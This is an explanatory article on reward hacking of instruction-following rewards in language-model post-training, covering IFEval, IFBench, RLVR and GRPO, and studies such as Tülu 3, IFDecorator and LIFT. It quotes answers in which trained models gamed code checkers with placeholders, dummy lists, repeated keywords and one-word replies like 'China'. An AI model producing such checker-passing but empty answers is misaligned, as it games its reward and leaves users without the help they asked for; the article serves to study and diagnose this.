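# Reward Hacking of Instruction-Following Metrics in Language Model Post-Training

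## What an instruction-following score measures and how it becomes a reward

Reward hacking of instruction-following metrics occurs when training raises a language model's score for obeying instructions without making its answers better. Developers want models to meet the conditions people attach to a question, such as a word limit or a required keyword. They score answers on how well they meet these conditions and use the scores in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This often works as intended, but an answer can pass every check and still be of little use to the person who asked, and the training makes such answers more frequent too.

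### The request and its constraints

Suppose a shop employee types: "Write a reply to a customer whose parcel is five days late. Use fewer than 100 words, include the word 'refund', and keep a polite tone." The request is the task itself, which is to write a reply to the customer. The constraints are the conditions on the form of the answer, which are the word limit, the keyword and the tone. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) likewise divides prompts into a task and one or more output constraints.

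A short program can check the word limit and the keyword by counting words and searching for "refund". Checking politeness requires a judgment of meaning or style. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) call constraints like the first two "hard" and those that need such a judgment "soft". A code checker is a program that returns pass or fail for a hard constraint. For a soft constraint, developers usually ask another language model, called the judge, whether the answer complies.

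The division between constraints checked by a program and those sent to a judge is partly a practical choice. Peng and colleagues treat only length, format and keywords as hard constraints and send everything else to the judge, including conditions such as "answer in French", which other researchers check with a program.

Peng and colleagues also tested how well each kind of checker handles each kind of constraint. They used pairs of answers in which the worse one broke either hard or soft constraints, and the checker had to pick the better one. When the worse answer broke hard constraints, code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, 31.5%. For soft constraints, code picked correctly 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Random picking would get half right, and some scores are lower presumably because a checker earned no credit when it scored both answers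 the same. QwQ-32B did especially badly on keywords and length, which they attribute to weak counting. The results support giving each kind of constraint its own checker, though 48.1% is still a low score for soft constraints.

None of the three checks in the shop example concerns the late parcel, so a courteous forty-word note about a refund on some other order would pass them all. Shortcut answers arise because the checks leave out what the reply is supposed to be about.

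### IFEval and its two ways of counting

Most work on code-checked instructions goes back to IFEval, a benchmark that researchers at Google and Yale released in November 2023. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wanted a test that anyone could repeat. Human raters were slow and expensive, and a model acting as rater might be wrong. Some instructions, such as "write with a funny tone", also had no clear standard for a rater to apply. So they included only instructions that a simple program can verify.

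Zhou and colleagues settled on 25 constraint templates with slots for numbers and words. Some concern keywords or how often a word or letter appears. Others set the response's language or its number of words, sentences, paragraphs or bullet points. The rest require features such as a title in double angle brackets, JSON output, all capitals, a fixed closing phrase, or no commas. The researchers chose constraints they thought were either easy to verify or common in real use, so the templates are not a representative sample of what people ask for.

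"Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models" produced its 541 prompts by attaching one to three constraints to each of a set of base prompts, using a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then editing the results by hand.

IFEval reports a strict and a loose accuracy. The strict version runs the checker on the unedited response, which fails some responses unfairly. For example, if a response must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks break the match. The loose version therefore checks eight variants of the response and passes it if any variant passes. The variants come from every combination of three edits (removing the asterisks, the first line, or the last line), including no edit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the loose version also passes some responses that violate the instructions.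 For example, a 104-word reply meets a 100-word limit once the checker removes the opening line "Sure, here it is:". In their results, GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.89% of prompts under the strict check and 79.30% under the loose one.

How one counts a partly compliant answer matters more. Say the model writes the shop employee a polite reply that mentions a refund but runs to 130 words. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the reply gets 0 for length, 1 for the keyword and 1 for tone. Per-constraint accuracy is the mean of these scores, (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, and all-constraints accuracy is their product, 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. Over the whole IFEval benchmark, the corresponding measures are instruction-level accuracy, the share of all constraints met, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts with every constraint met.

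The gap between the two measures widens as a prompt includes more constraints. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all three constraints in a prompt only 73% of the time. PaLM 2 S, the weaker of the two models Zhou and colleagues tested, had a strict accuracy of 55.76% per constraint and 43.07% for meeting every constraint in a prompt.

Either way, the score measures only whether the response satisfies the constraints. In one sample prompt, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, in fewer than 487 words. The sample response (John Gamgee, London, 1876) is about a dozen words long, so it passes the check. It would also pass if the name were wrong. This does little harm in a benchmark, because other tests cover factual accuracy and the models tested in 2023 had not been trained against these checkers.

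Scores have since risen substantially. Pyatkin and colleagues noted that by mid-2025 many leading models scored above 80%, some with as few as two billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 93.8%, compared with 68.1% on IFBench, a later benchmark with different constraint types.

### Where reinforcement learning comes in

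A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which is labeled better, often through direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning on automatic checks generally comes last.

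*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) presented the recipe that set this order for much open research and reported scores after each stage. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% on IFEval after supervised fine-tuning, 81.1% after preference tuning and 82.4% after reinforcement learning, so the last stage added little. Pyatkin and colleagues gained much more from reinforcement learning when they trained the same preference-tuned model on a larger and more varied set of constraints, reaching 92.2%.

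Not every model goes through all of these stages. Ettinger and colleagues use the full sequence for their main models but also ran reinforcement learning straight from the base model, in one case on instruction constraints alone. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model that went from supervised fine-tuning to 200 steps of reinforcement learning with no preference stage in between.

The model that reinforcement learning starts from affects the result. In experiments on grade-school mathematics, Lambert and colleagues found that a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning could reach the same training reward as a preference-tuned one, but it moved further from where it began, and starting from the stronger model usually gave better test results. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports that the 7-billion-parameter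 Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during preference tuning and persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

Lambert and colleagues named their last stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier practice had relied on a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces it with an automatic check. For a prompt x and an answer y the reward is

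v(x, y) = α if the check passes, and 0 otherwise,

with α set to 10 after pilot runs. Training adjusts the policy, meaning the model in training, so as to maximise the expected value of v minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Half of the 29,946 training prompts were ordinary instructions to which the team had attached constraints from IFEval's list, each with its own checker. The other half were mathematics problems with known answers.

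Pyatkin and colleagues call the instruction-following version IF-RLVR, in which the reward is the score from code checkers for the constraints in the prompt. Despite the shared name, this reward captures less of what the user wanted than the reward in mathematics, where a matching final answer shows that the model has done most of it. For example, checking the word count of the reply to the customer shows very little about the rest of the reply.

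When a prompt has several constraints, the developer must also decide how to combine the results, and this choice strongly affects how a model can game the reward. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest option, the fraction of constraints met. Under that rule, the 130-word reply to the customer earns 0.67.

Reinforcement learning works on such rewards because the policy already produces good answers some of the time. Peng and colleagues sampled many answers to each IFEval prompt from two models and found that the chance of at least one full pass in 64 attempts was more than 20% higher than the chance of a full pass in one. Training can make those occasional passes routine, and it can do the same for any other answer that scores well, whatever the reason.

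### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Much of the IF-RLVR research uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the checkers score them. Each answer then receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Four answers to the shop employee might be scored as follows, with the fraction of constraints met as the reward.

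| Reply | Constraints met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 words, has "refund", polite | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +1.51 |
| 130 words, has "refund", polite | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.30 |
| 140 words, no "refund", polite | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.90 |
| 90 words, no "refund", curt | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.90 |

The mean reward is 0.583 and the standard deviation is 0.276, so the 85-word reply gets (1 − 0.583) / 0.276 = 1.51. *OR Else* (2026) points out that such estimates depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four would give +1.31, +0.26, −0.78 and −0.78, but would not change the order.

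Every token of an answer, roughly a word or piece of a word, receives the same advantage. The update therefore reinforces everything about the 85-word reply, including features that did not affect its score. If the reply was vague about the parcel, vagueness becomes a little more likely.

The 130-word reply breaks the word limit but still gets a positive advantage, because the other replies were worse on average. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues trace several problems to this relative scoring. If all replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The advantages also don't reflect the absolute level of the rewards. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.67 give advantages of +0.58 three times and −1.73 once. Rewards of 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 0 give the same advantages, so replies that meet one constraint in three are reinforced as strongly as perfect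 ones.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. Suppose a difficult prompt has a single pass-or-fail check and the model samples 16 answers, the number that Pyatkin and colleagues used. If one answer passes and fifteen fail, the passing answer's advantage is √15, or about 3.9. If that answer passed by using a shortcut while the other fifteen were serious attempts, the update pushes the model hardest towards the shortcut.

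### What counts as reward hacking

The term "reward hacking" is older than chatbots of this kind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) applied it to cases where a designer's written objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which can close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The paper lists several causes, including Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions may stop doing so under strong optimisation. For example, the robot's bleach use might track how much it cleans until bleach use becomes the reward and the robot pours bleach down the drain.

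Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what training optimises. The pair is hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In their example, a household wants three rooms clean and values them equally, but the robot's proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2).

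The shop example is hackable in this sense. One policy always sends a helpful reply of 105 words, which meets two of the three constraints. Another always sends the polite but unhelpful reply "We would be glad to discuss a refund. Kind regards", which meets all three. The proxy scores the second policy higher, while the employee would surely prefer the longer reply and cut a few words.

But we learn little about a particular reward from knowing that it is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Practically every useful proxy is therefore hackable, and we still need to know whether training actually leads to the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative for this reason.

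*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when the trained policy has lower true reward than the base policy. In post-training, the obvious base policy is the reference model, and a researcher can apply the test by rating both models' response quality, meaning how well their answers serve the request apart from the constraint checks. Because the test compares totals, a model that improved on most prompts but gave empty courtesies on the rest might pass. For instruction following, it is more useful to define reward hacking broadly, as raising the reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what the reward was meant to measure.

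In Lambert and colleagues' final RLVR runs, some 8-billion-parameter models scored as high as 84.8% on IFEval but tended to do worse on other benchmarks, and the team released a checkpoint that scored 82.4%. This pattern suggests hacking but doesn't prove it, because training on one skill can also erode others through forgetting.

Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation, the general name for pushing a proxy too far. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does worse on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does better on the proxy, even on fresh examples, but the proxy no longer matches the goal. Lambert calls this a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem. Running the same code checkers on new prompts can therefore expose overfitting but not reward hacking, because the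 empty courtesy passes on new prompts too. Detecting reward hacking takes a separate measure of response quality.

A model's failure to comply is not reward hacking either. If the employee asks for fewer than 100 words and gets 130, the score falls, and the reward correctly reflects the failure.

Some cases are harder to classify as reward hacking. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. The constraint conflicts with writing a good recipe, and they found that models trained with IF-RLVR tend to prioritize the constraint. The recipe is worse as a result, but the user did ask for the constraint, so whether this is hacking depends on whether the user would rather have given up the constraint or the quality of the recipe.

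The definition does not require a plan to cheat, though the word "hacking" also suggests one. Amodei and colleagues observe that from the agent's side an exploitable reward "is not a bug, but simply how the environment works". In GRPO, the policy writes answers, the checkers score them, and an update raises the probability of answers that scored above their group's average. These updates can make a model use a shortcut more often even if it has no representation of the checker. Showing that a model does represent its grader requires evidence other than a high score on a bad answer.

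## Code checkers and the empty answers they accept

Code checkers are usually only a few lines of Python, and an answer with no real content can pass one. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a blog post title wrapped in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. The model replies `<<title>>` and earns the full reward.

### One checker, step by step

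The check in this example is a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in text. One way to write it is `<<.+>>`, which matches two opening angle brackets, at least one character of any kind, and two closing angle brackets, all on the same line. The program returns 1 if it finds a match anywhere in the answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the post is about heating bills. Five possible answers would score as follows.

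| Answer | Pattern found? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `<<Seven Ways to Cut Your Heating Bill>>` | yes | 1 |
| `<<title>>` | yes | 1 |
| `<<Banana Bread>>` | yes | 1 |
| `<Seven Ways to Cut Your Heating Bill>` | no | 0 |
| `Seven Ways to Cut Your Heating Bill` | no | 0 |

Most people would prefer either of the failing answers to `<<title>>`, since the missing brackets are easy to add. The program cannot rank them that way because it receives only the answer, not the request, and the `.+` in the middle of the pattern accepts any characters. It also doesn't check the rest of the answer, so an essay on another subject passes if it contains `<<x>>`.

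Other checkers are just as narrow. If the user wants five paragraphs with three asterisks between them, the checker can split the answer at the asterisks and count the pieces that aren't blank. A piece that contains only the words "Paragraph 1" would then count as a paragraph.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, write the reward in a way that makes the gap easy to see. They call the request x, the constraints c₁ to cₙ and the answer y. Each checker vᵢ(cᵢ, y) returns 1 if the answer meets constraint cᵢ and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average:

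r(c, y) = (1/n) · Σ vᵢ(cᵢ, y)

The request x does not appear on the right-hand side, so two answers that pass the same checks earn the same reward, even if one serves the request fully and the other ignores it. The same holds if the developer gives a reward only when every check passes, because that reward, too, depends only on the vᵢ.

### Why training favours the easiest passing text

Empty answers take over because answers with more content have more chances to break a constraint, so they fail more often. Equal rewards alone don't explain the shift. If every answer in a GRPO group passes, all the advantages are zero, and the policy keeps writing the same mixture of full and empty answers.

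If a prompt bans commas and each sentence the model writes has a 1% chance of containing one, an answer of thirty sentences passes 74% of the time (0.99 to the power of 30) and an answer of one sentence passes 99% of the time. In a group of eight long answers and eight short ones, typically six of the long answers and all of the short ones pass. The mean reward is then 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and each failing answer gets −2.65. The advantage averages −0.38 over the long answers and +0.38 over the short ones. The update therefore shifts the policy towards short answers, even though the reward has no term for length and most of the long answers passed.

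Difficult prompts strengthen this effect, and developers often choose them because easy prompts teach the policy little. Guo and colleagues kept only prompts on which the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct passed at least one of eight attempts but no more than half. They then trained with groups of five answers. In a group of that size, a placeholder that passes while four serious attempts fail gets an advantage of +2.

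Training can reinforce a shortcut only after the policy produces it, and the prompts make this likely. Many constraints include an example of the required format, such as `<<title>>`, `[author]` or `*highlighted section*`, and the example itself passes the check. Language models often copy a few words from their prompts, and a model that copies the example will pass.

When a constraint sets a minimum length, a one-word answer fails. The easiest way to pass is then to write something long that doesn't risk breaking the other constraints, such as the same phrase repeated many times.

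### An early report in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues described the problem in *Tülu 3* in November 2024. In one set of experiments, they trained only on their prompts with IFEval constraints and varied β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model, from 0.1 down to 0.01. They found that at 0.01, the weakest penalty, the model "does not output meaningful content".

For comparison, they printed five answers from the run with β = 0.1, which they considered free of over-optimisation. All five prompts ask the model to measure the length of a pen in centimetres, each with a different constraint. When the constraint banned three unusual words, the model gave a sensible reply of 14 to 15.5 cm. When it had to include "timberlike" and "unconnectedly", it estimated the length and then wrote a paragraph about what "unconnectedly" might mean. When told to use "craspedodromous"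 25 times, it declined, saying this would be tedious.

In another of the five, the letter "e" should appear 14 times. The model gave a length and added that "e" appears 14 times in the answer, but it appears 15 times. A code checker counts the letters regardless of the count stated in the answer, which is an advantage over a judge that might accept that count without checking.

The last prompt required five paragraphs separated by dividers. The model wrote the dividers and the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5", but no text under any label. So even the run meant to show healthy behaviour produced the kind of answer that a paragraph counter accepts. The request may partly explain this, since a language model cannot measure a pen it has not seen and so had little to write in five paragraphs. The examples are also anecdotal, because Lambert and colleagues did not count how often such answers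 occurred at either setting.

They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that compares each answer's reward with an estimate from a second network, whereas GRPO compares it with the group's average. Empty answers can therefore arise without GRPO's group scoring. They also gave a penalty of 10 to any answer that reached the maximum length unfinished, to teach the model to complete its answers. Very short answers never incur this penalty, so it probably made them slightly safer still.

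### Four kinds of shortcut

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without IntentCheck, their test of whether an answer serves the request, and collected examples of the model gaming its reward. They describe four recurring patterns: copied format markers, dummy lists, repetition and copied section markers. The table gives an example of each from their transcripts.

| Pattern | Constraint in the prompt | From the model's answer |
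|---|---|---|
| Copied format marker | At least two placeholders in square brackets, such as `[author]` | `[author] is very proud to have [team] play at [place]` |
| Dummy list | Exactly three bullet points | `bullet 2 - a concise question` |
| Repetition | At least three highlighted sections, all in capitals | `*SECTION* OF THE TEXT`, many times over |
| Copied section marker | Four sections, each starting with "Section X" | `Section 1 - Section 1: Section 1 starts with "Section 1"` |

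The answer with the placeholders was a reply to a question about a passage on sport in Plymouth. The user asked which British Basketball League team is based in the city. The passage names the Plymouth Raiders, but the model wrote `[team]` where the name belonged, so the reply left out the one fact the user wanted. The constraint did call for placeholders, but two anywhere else in the reply would have satisfied it.

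The dummy list was the model's response to a request for a dialogue about technology in question-and-answer form. Its second bullet point describes what a second bullet point might contain, and its third introduces a detailed explanation that the model never gives.

The repeated phrase came from a prompt that asked the model to suggest a title for a long passage about the government of Washington, D.C. The model had taken the word "section" from the sample of highlighting in the constraint. For constraints that count words or characters, Guo and colleagues give an even simpler example of repetition, "p p p".

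The answer with the section markers is less clear-cut. The user wanted a question about a player's experience of logging in to a game and patching it. Three of the four sections contain little more than an announcement of the section, but the fourth contains a question about what logging in and patching were like for the player. The question is poor, but a reader could find it and use it.

A month earlier, Pyatkin and colleagues had printed an example of repetition under a constraint that ruled out short answers. The user asked which price cut would bring in the most profit for a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each. The answer had to be at least 972 words long, use "interview" at least five times, include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections. The model wrote the five required words in bold over and over, which met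 the keyword, highlighting and length constraints all at once. The part of the answer that the paper prints contains no arithmetic.

Some empty answers fit none of the four patterns well. In another transcript collected by Guo and colleagues, the user wanted a table comparing how different ligands affect the light emission of lanthanide complexes, and the answer had to include the word "assistant". The model wrote several sentences about how helpful the assistant is for chemical studies. Apart from a few leftover title markers, these are ordinary sentences that mention the right subject, so a program that searches for dummy entries or repeated letters would not catch them. Guo and colleagues based their classification on answers they happened to observe, mostly from small models, and they call for a fuller one.

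### A run in which the answers shrank

Printed examples show that empty answers occur but not how common they become. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) followed a training run step by step in *LIFT*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on IFTrain, the set of constraints and checkers that Pyatkin and colleagues had released for IF-RLVR. An answer received a reward of 1 if it met every constraint in its prompt and 1/256 otherwise. The training used GRPO, which computes the same advantages from these rewards as from 1 and 0.

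Every ten steps they collected 200 answers to prompts held out of training. The median answer length fell from 114 words at the start to 28.5 at step 180 and 18 at step 390, when the run ended. They also tracked the share of answers that had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8, which under this reward means passing every check. This share was 28.5% at step 180 and 38% at step 390, and it was still rising. Meanwhile, the model's scores on benchmarks with similar constraints improved.

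Some of these short answers may be appropriate, since some prompts deserve a short reply. But that does not easily explain why answers to the same kind of prompt became more than four fifths shorter during training. When Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on LIFT-Train, their own set of document-drafting tasks with a reward that also covers content, the median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. This comparison is only suggestive, because those tasks call for longer answers anyway.

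The figures for step 180 also imply that many short answers failed. A median of 28.5 words means that at least half of the 200 answers had fewer than 30 words, yet only 57 were both short and high-scoring. At least 43 short answers must therefore have broken a constraint. Goldstein and colleagues report that the reward had reached 1.0 by then, but that figure presumably describes the typical answer or the training prompts, not the average over these 200. It looks as though the model had learned to be brief in general, even when its answers broke a constraint. One would expect this from updates that reinforce everything about a passing answer.

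The length kept falling after the reward levelled off, and nothing in the reward would have pushed the length back up. When every answer in a group passes, the reward produces no update, so the later decline probably came from prompts on which some answers still failed.

The kind of shortcut also changed during the run. At step 180, Goldstein and colleagues found answers that contained only the items a constraint required. By step 390, they also saw section headers with nothing beneath them and a single phrase repeated at length.

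They print two answers that earned the full reward. The first prompt contains a problem about counting the ways to write 20 as the sum of four non-negative whole numbers, first without restrictions and then under two sets of conditions. The constraint was to include quotes within quotes within quotes, alternating between double and single quotation marks. The model produced a long string of quotation marks with numbers between them, mostly in ascending order, which ends at 427, well short of 1,771, the answer to the first part of the problem. The checker presumably checks the order of the quotation marks, and the string contains many of them.

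The other prompt was a request for a chapter of an alternate history of the Xinhai Revolution of 1911–1912, with no word used more than four times. The model's entire answer was "China".

This second transcript shows most clearly how adding content raises the risk of failing. In ordinary English prose, "the" makes up roughly one word in twenty, so a thousand-word chapter would use it about fifty times. A writer could avoid this with great effort, or by keeping the chapter very short, but almost any natural attempt at the task fails. The model had learned to give a one-word answer, which always passes this constraint because it cannot repeat a word. The answer has at least some connection with the topic, though the checker did not reward that.

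All these measurements come from one run with one fairly small model. They show how far this reward can shift a model's answers in 390 steps, but not how quickly a larger model's answers would shift in the same way.

### Whether stricter checkers would help

A developer could close each gap as it appears, for example by making the title checker reject the literal word "title" between the brackets, but `<<blog title>>` and `<<my post>>` would still pass. A longer list of banned strings would catch these too. Guo and colleagues keep such a list for each of their trap prompts and use the lists to measure how often a model takes shortcuts. They keep the lists out of the reward because a policy trained against them could learn to avoid the listed strings and still write empty answers in some other form.

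A minimum length has a similar weakness. It would have ruled out "China" and most of the other short answers in the run by Goldstein and colleagues. But the flower shop prompt already had a minimum of 972 words, and the model filled the space with keywords. If the checker also forbade repetition, the model might turn to filler like the sentences about the helpful assistant. Each rule blocks one kind of empty answer, but the others still earn the same reward as a good answer.

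Developers can also change the prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues had people check that the request and the constraint were compatible in every prompt of their benchmark, IFBench. They built their training prompts automatically, by appending constraints to sampled requests, and used a list of conflicts only to keep contradictory constraints out of the same prompt. A constraint could still clash with the request, as a limit on repeated words does with a request for a chapter of history.

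Pairing requests with constraints that suit them would let more of the serious attempts pass. In the comma-ban example, if all eight long answers had passed as well as the eight short ones, every advantage would have been zero and training would not have favoured short answers. Nobody appears to have tested how much better pairing would help. It would also leave the rewards unchanged, so training would not discourage a policy that had already learned to write `<<title>>`.

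## Learning the tested constraint types instead of the skill

A model can also raise its instruction-following score while still answering requests well. IFEval has only 25 constraint templates, and a developer can generate thousands of training prompts from each. With enough of this training, a model reliably wraps titles in double angle brackets, avoids commas and keeps to word limits. People read the score as a measure of how well the model follows instructions in general, but it may measure only how well the model follows those 25 types of constraint.

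If the shop employee wants the order number in the second sentence of the reply, a model trained to include keywords anywhere in an answer may put it in the first or last sentence. IFEval would not detect this weakness, because none of its templates specifies which sentence must contain a keyword.

This is overfitting in Lambert's sense, but to types of constraint rather than individual prompts. Detecting it requires new templates, because a model that has overfitted this way can still do well on new prompts built from the old ones.

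### IFBench and the gap in 2025

Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench in July 2025 to provide them. They asked language-model users outside their team what constraints they had tried, wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, and kept the 58 that a Python function could easily check. These include writing every Nth word in French, using only words whose length is a prime number, and writing two statements for every question. The benchmark's 300 prompts mostly combine one or two of these constraints with a request from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

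The leading models GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on the new constraints in IFBench, at a time when many models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. They note that developers commonly generate training data aimed at instruction following, and that Nvidia's technical report for Nemotron-4 340B describes combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

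The gap alone doesn't establish overfitting, because IFBench is also harder. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging constraints, and a model trained for neither benchmark would presumably follow a word limit more easily than a prime-number rule. Their training experiments are better evidence because they varied what the model was trained on and kept the test the same.

### What carries over to new constraints

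Most of these experiments started from the preference-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B. In one set of runs, Pyatkin and colleagues trained on IFTrain, their 29 new training constraints, together with 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's templates. The IFEval score was highest with all 25. The IFBench score depended much less on the number of IFEval templates used, so part of what a model gains from training on them helps only on IFEval.

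They also varied the numbers inside the templates. For the constraint "at most N sentences", one model was trained on values of N from 20 to 40 and tested on values from 1 to 20. Models trained on a range separate from the test's consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better.

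The models may have partly learned what an answer of a familiar length looks like, rather than how to count sentences. But a limit of 30 sentences is much looser than a limit of 10, and most ordinary answers already meet it, so the models may just have had little practice at keeping their answers short.

Another experiment left out one category of constraint at a time from training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints reduced the IFEval score most. Leaving out constraints on upper and lower case, or on formats such as titles and bullet points, made hardly any difference, and the model still reached 89.65%. The starting model already met 94.2% of the format constraints and 82.9% of the case constraints, compared with 68.6% of the length constraints. It therefore had less left to learn about format and case, so the small effect of leaving them out may not be due to transfer from the other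 categories.

Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also gave better results on both IFEval and IFBench than stopping at three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Perhaps a model that must satisfy many constraints at once cannot rely on a stock response to each.

The final recipe brought the model to 92.2% on IFEval and 44.6% on IFBench (the paper's introduction gives 45.9%). The released Tülu 3 8B scored 28.9% on IFBench. Compared with the preference-tuned model from which training started, the largest gain on IFBench was on constraints about individual words, where the score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. The score on counting constraints rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%. So the training improved the model on constraints outside its training list, though the model still failed more than half of IFBench.

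Some of those constraints were not very new, however. One appears on both lists, and several others have a close relative in IFTrain.

| Training constraint in IFTrain | Test constraint in IFBench |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
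| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Start and end the response with the same word | Start and end each paragraph with the same word |

This overlap is partly deliberate, since Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFTrain to teach the building blocks of such constraints. Many of the 58 test constraints have no similar constraint in IFTrain, and the published scores by category do not show how much of the gain came from the ones that do.

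A training method can have a large lead on familiar constraints but only a small one on unfamiliar constraints. In one comparison, two copies of the same preference-tuned model were trained on the same prompts, one with GRPO and the other with further DPO. GRPO led by ten points on IFEval (89.65% against 79.67%) but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%).

Testing on new constraint types doesn't rule out empty answers either. The string of nested quotation marks that Goldstein and colleagues found in their IFTrain run was a response to a constraint that is in IFBench but not in IFTrain. The model's tendency to write empty answers had apparently carried over to a constraint it was not trained on, which would raise its IFBench score as well.

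### Transfer to instructions that code cannot check

Real instructions often involve meaning, several turns of conversation or conditions that depend on one another. Goldstein and colleagues tested whether training on constraints helps with these too. They ran two Qwen2.5-7B models, one trained on IFTrain and the other on LIFT-Train's document-drafting tasks, on five benchmarks after 180 training steps. LIFT-Bench is the test counterpart of LIFT-Train. The last two benchmarks, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, come from other teams. AdvancedIF grades answers against expert-written criteria, and ComplexBench uses yes-or-no questions about human-written instructions. The table gives scores in percent, with the change from the untrained model in brackets.

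| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 (+5.2) | 72.3 (+1.1) |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 (+16.0) | 27.8 (+0.8) |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 (+2.8) | 82.2 (+39.9) |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 (−1.8) | 40.1 (+0.9) |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 (−0.8) | 32.7 (+0.3) |

The model gained 16 points on IFBench but did not improve on either outside benchmark. If it had only learned a list of templates, its scores elsewhere should have stayed about the same. A real drop in those scores would suggest that training also did some damage, and the collapse in answer length during the same run is an obvious possible cause.

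Each recipe seems to have trained the model for its own kind of test. Goldstein and colleagues take the table as a sign that IFTrain leads to more reward hacking than LIFT-Train, which improved all five scores. But LIFT-Train transferred hardly any better. Its 39.9-point gain came on a benchmark that shares its task generator and scoring function, and it gained about a point or less on the others. The table gives no margins of error. When Yoon and colleagues ran several other models three times each on one part of AdvancedIF, the standard deviations were as high as 1.4 points, so the small changes in both columns could be noise.

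Even within LIFT-Bench, changing only the layout of the task reduced the gain from training. Some of its tasks give an outline and attach constraints to particular sections, while others state every constraint for the whole document. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, on one kind and tested it on the other. Training on outlined tasks raised the score on whole-document tasks from 60.4% to 80.5%, compared with 89.6% after training on a mixture of both. Training on whole-document tasks raised the score on outlined tasks from 69.1% to 79.8%, compared with 91.9% for the mixture. The model therefore achieved roughly two thirds of the mixture's gain in the first case and half in the second.

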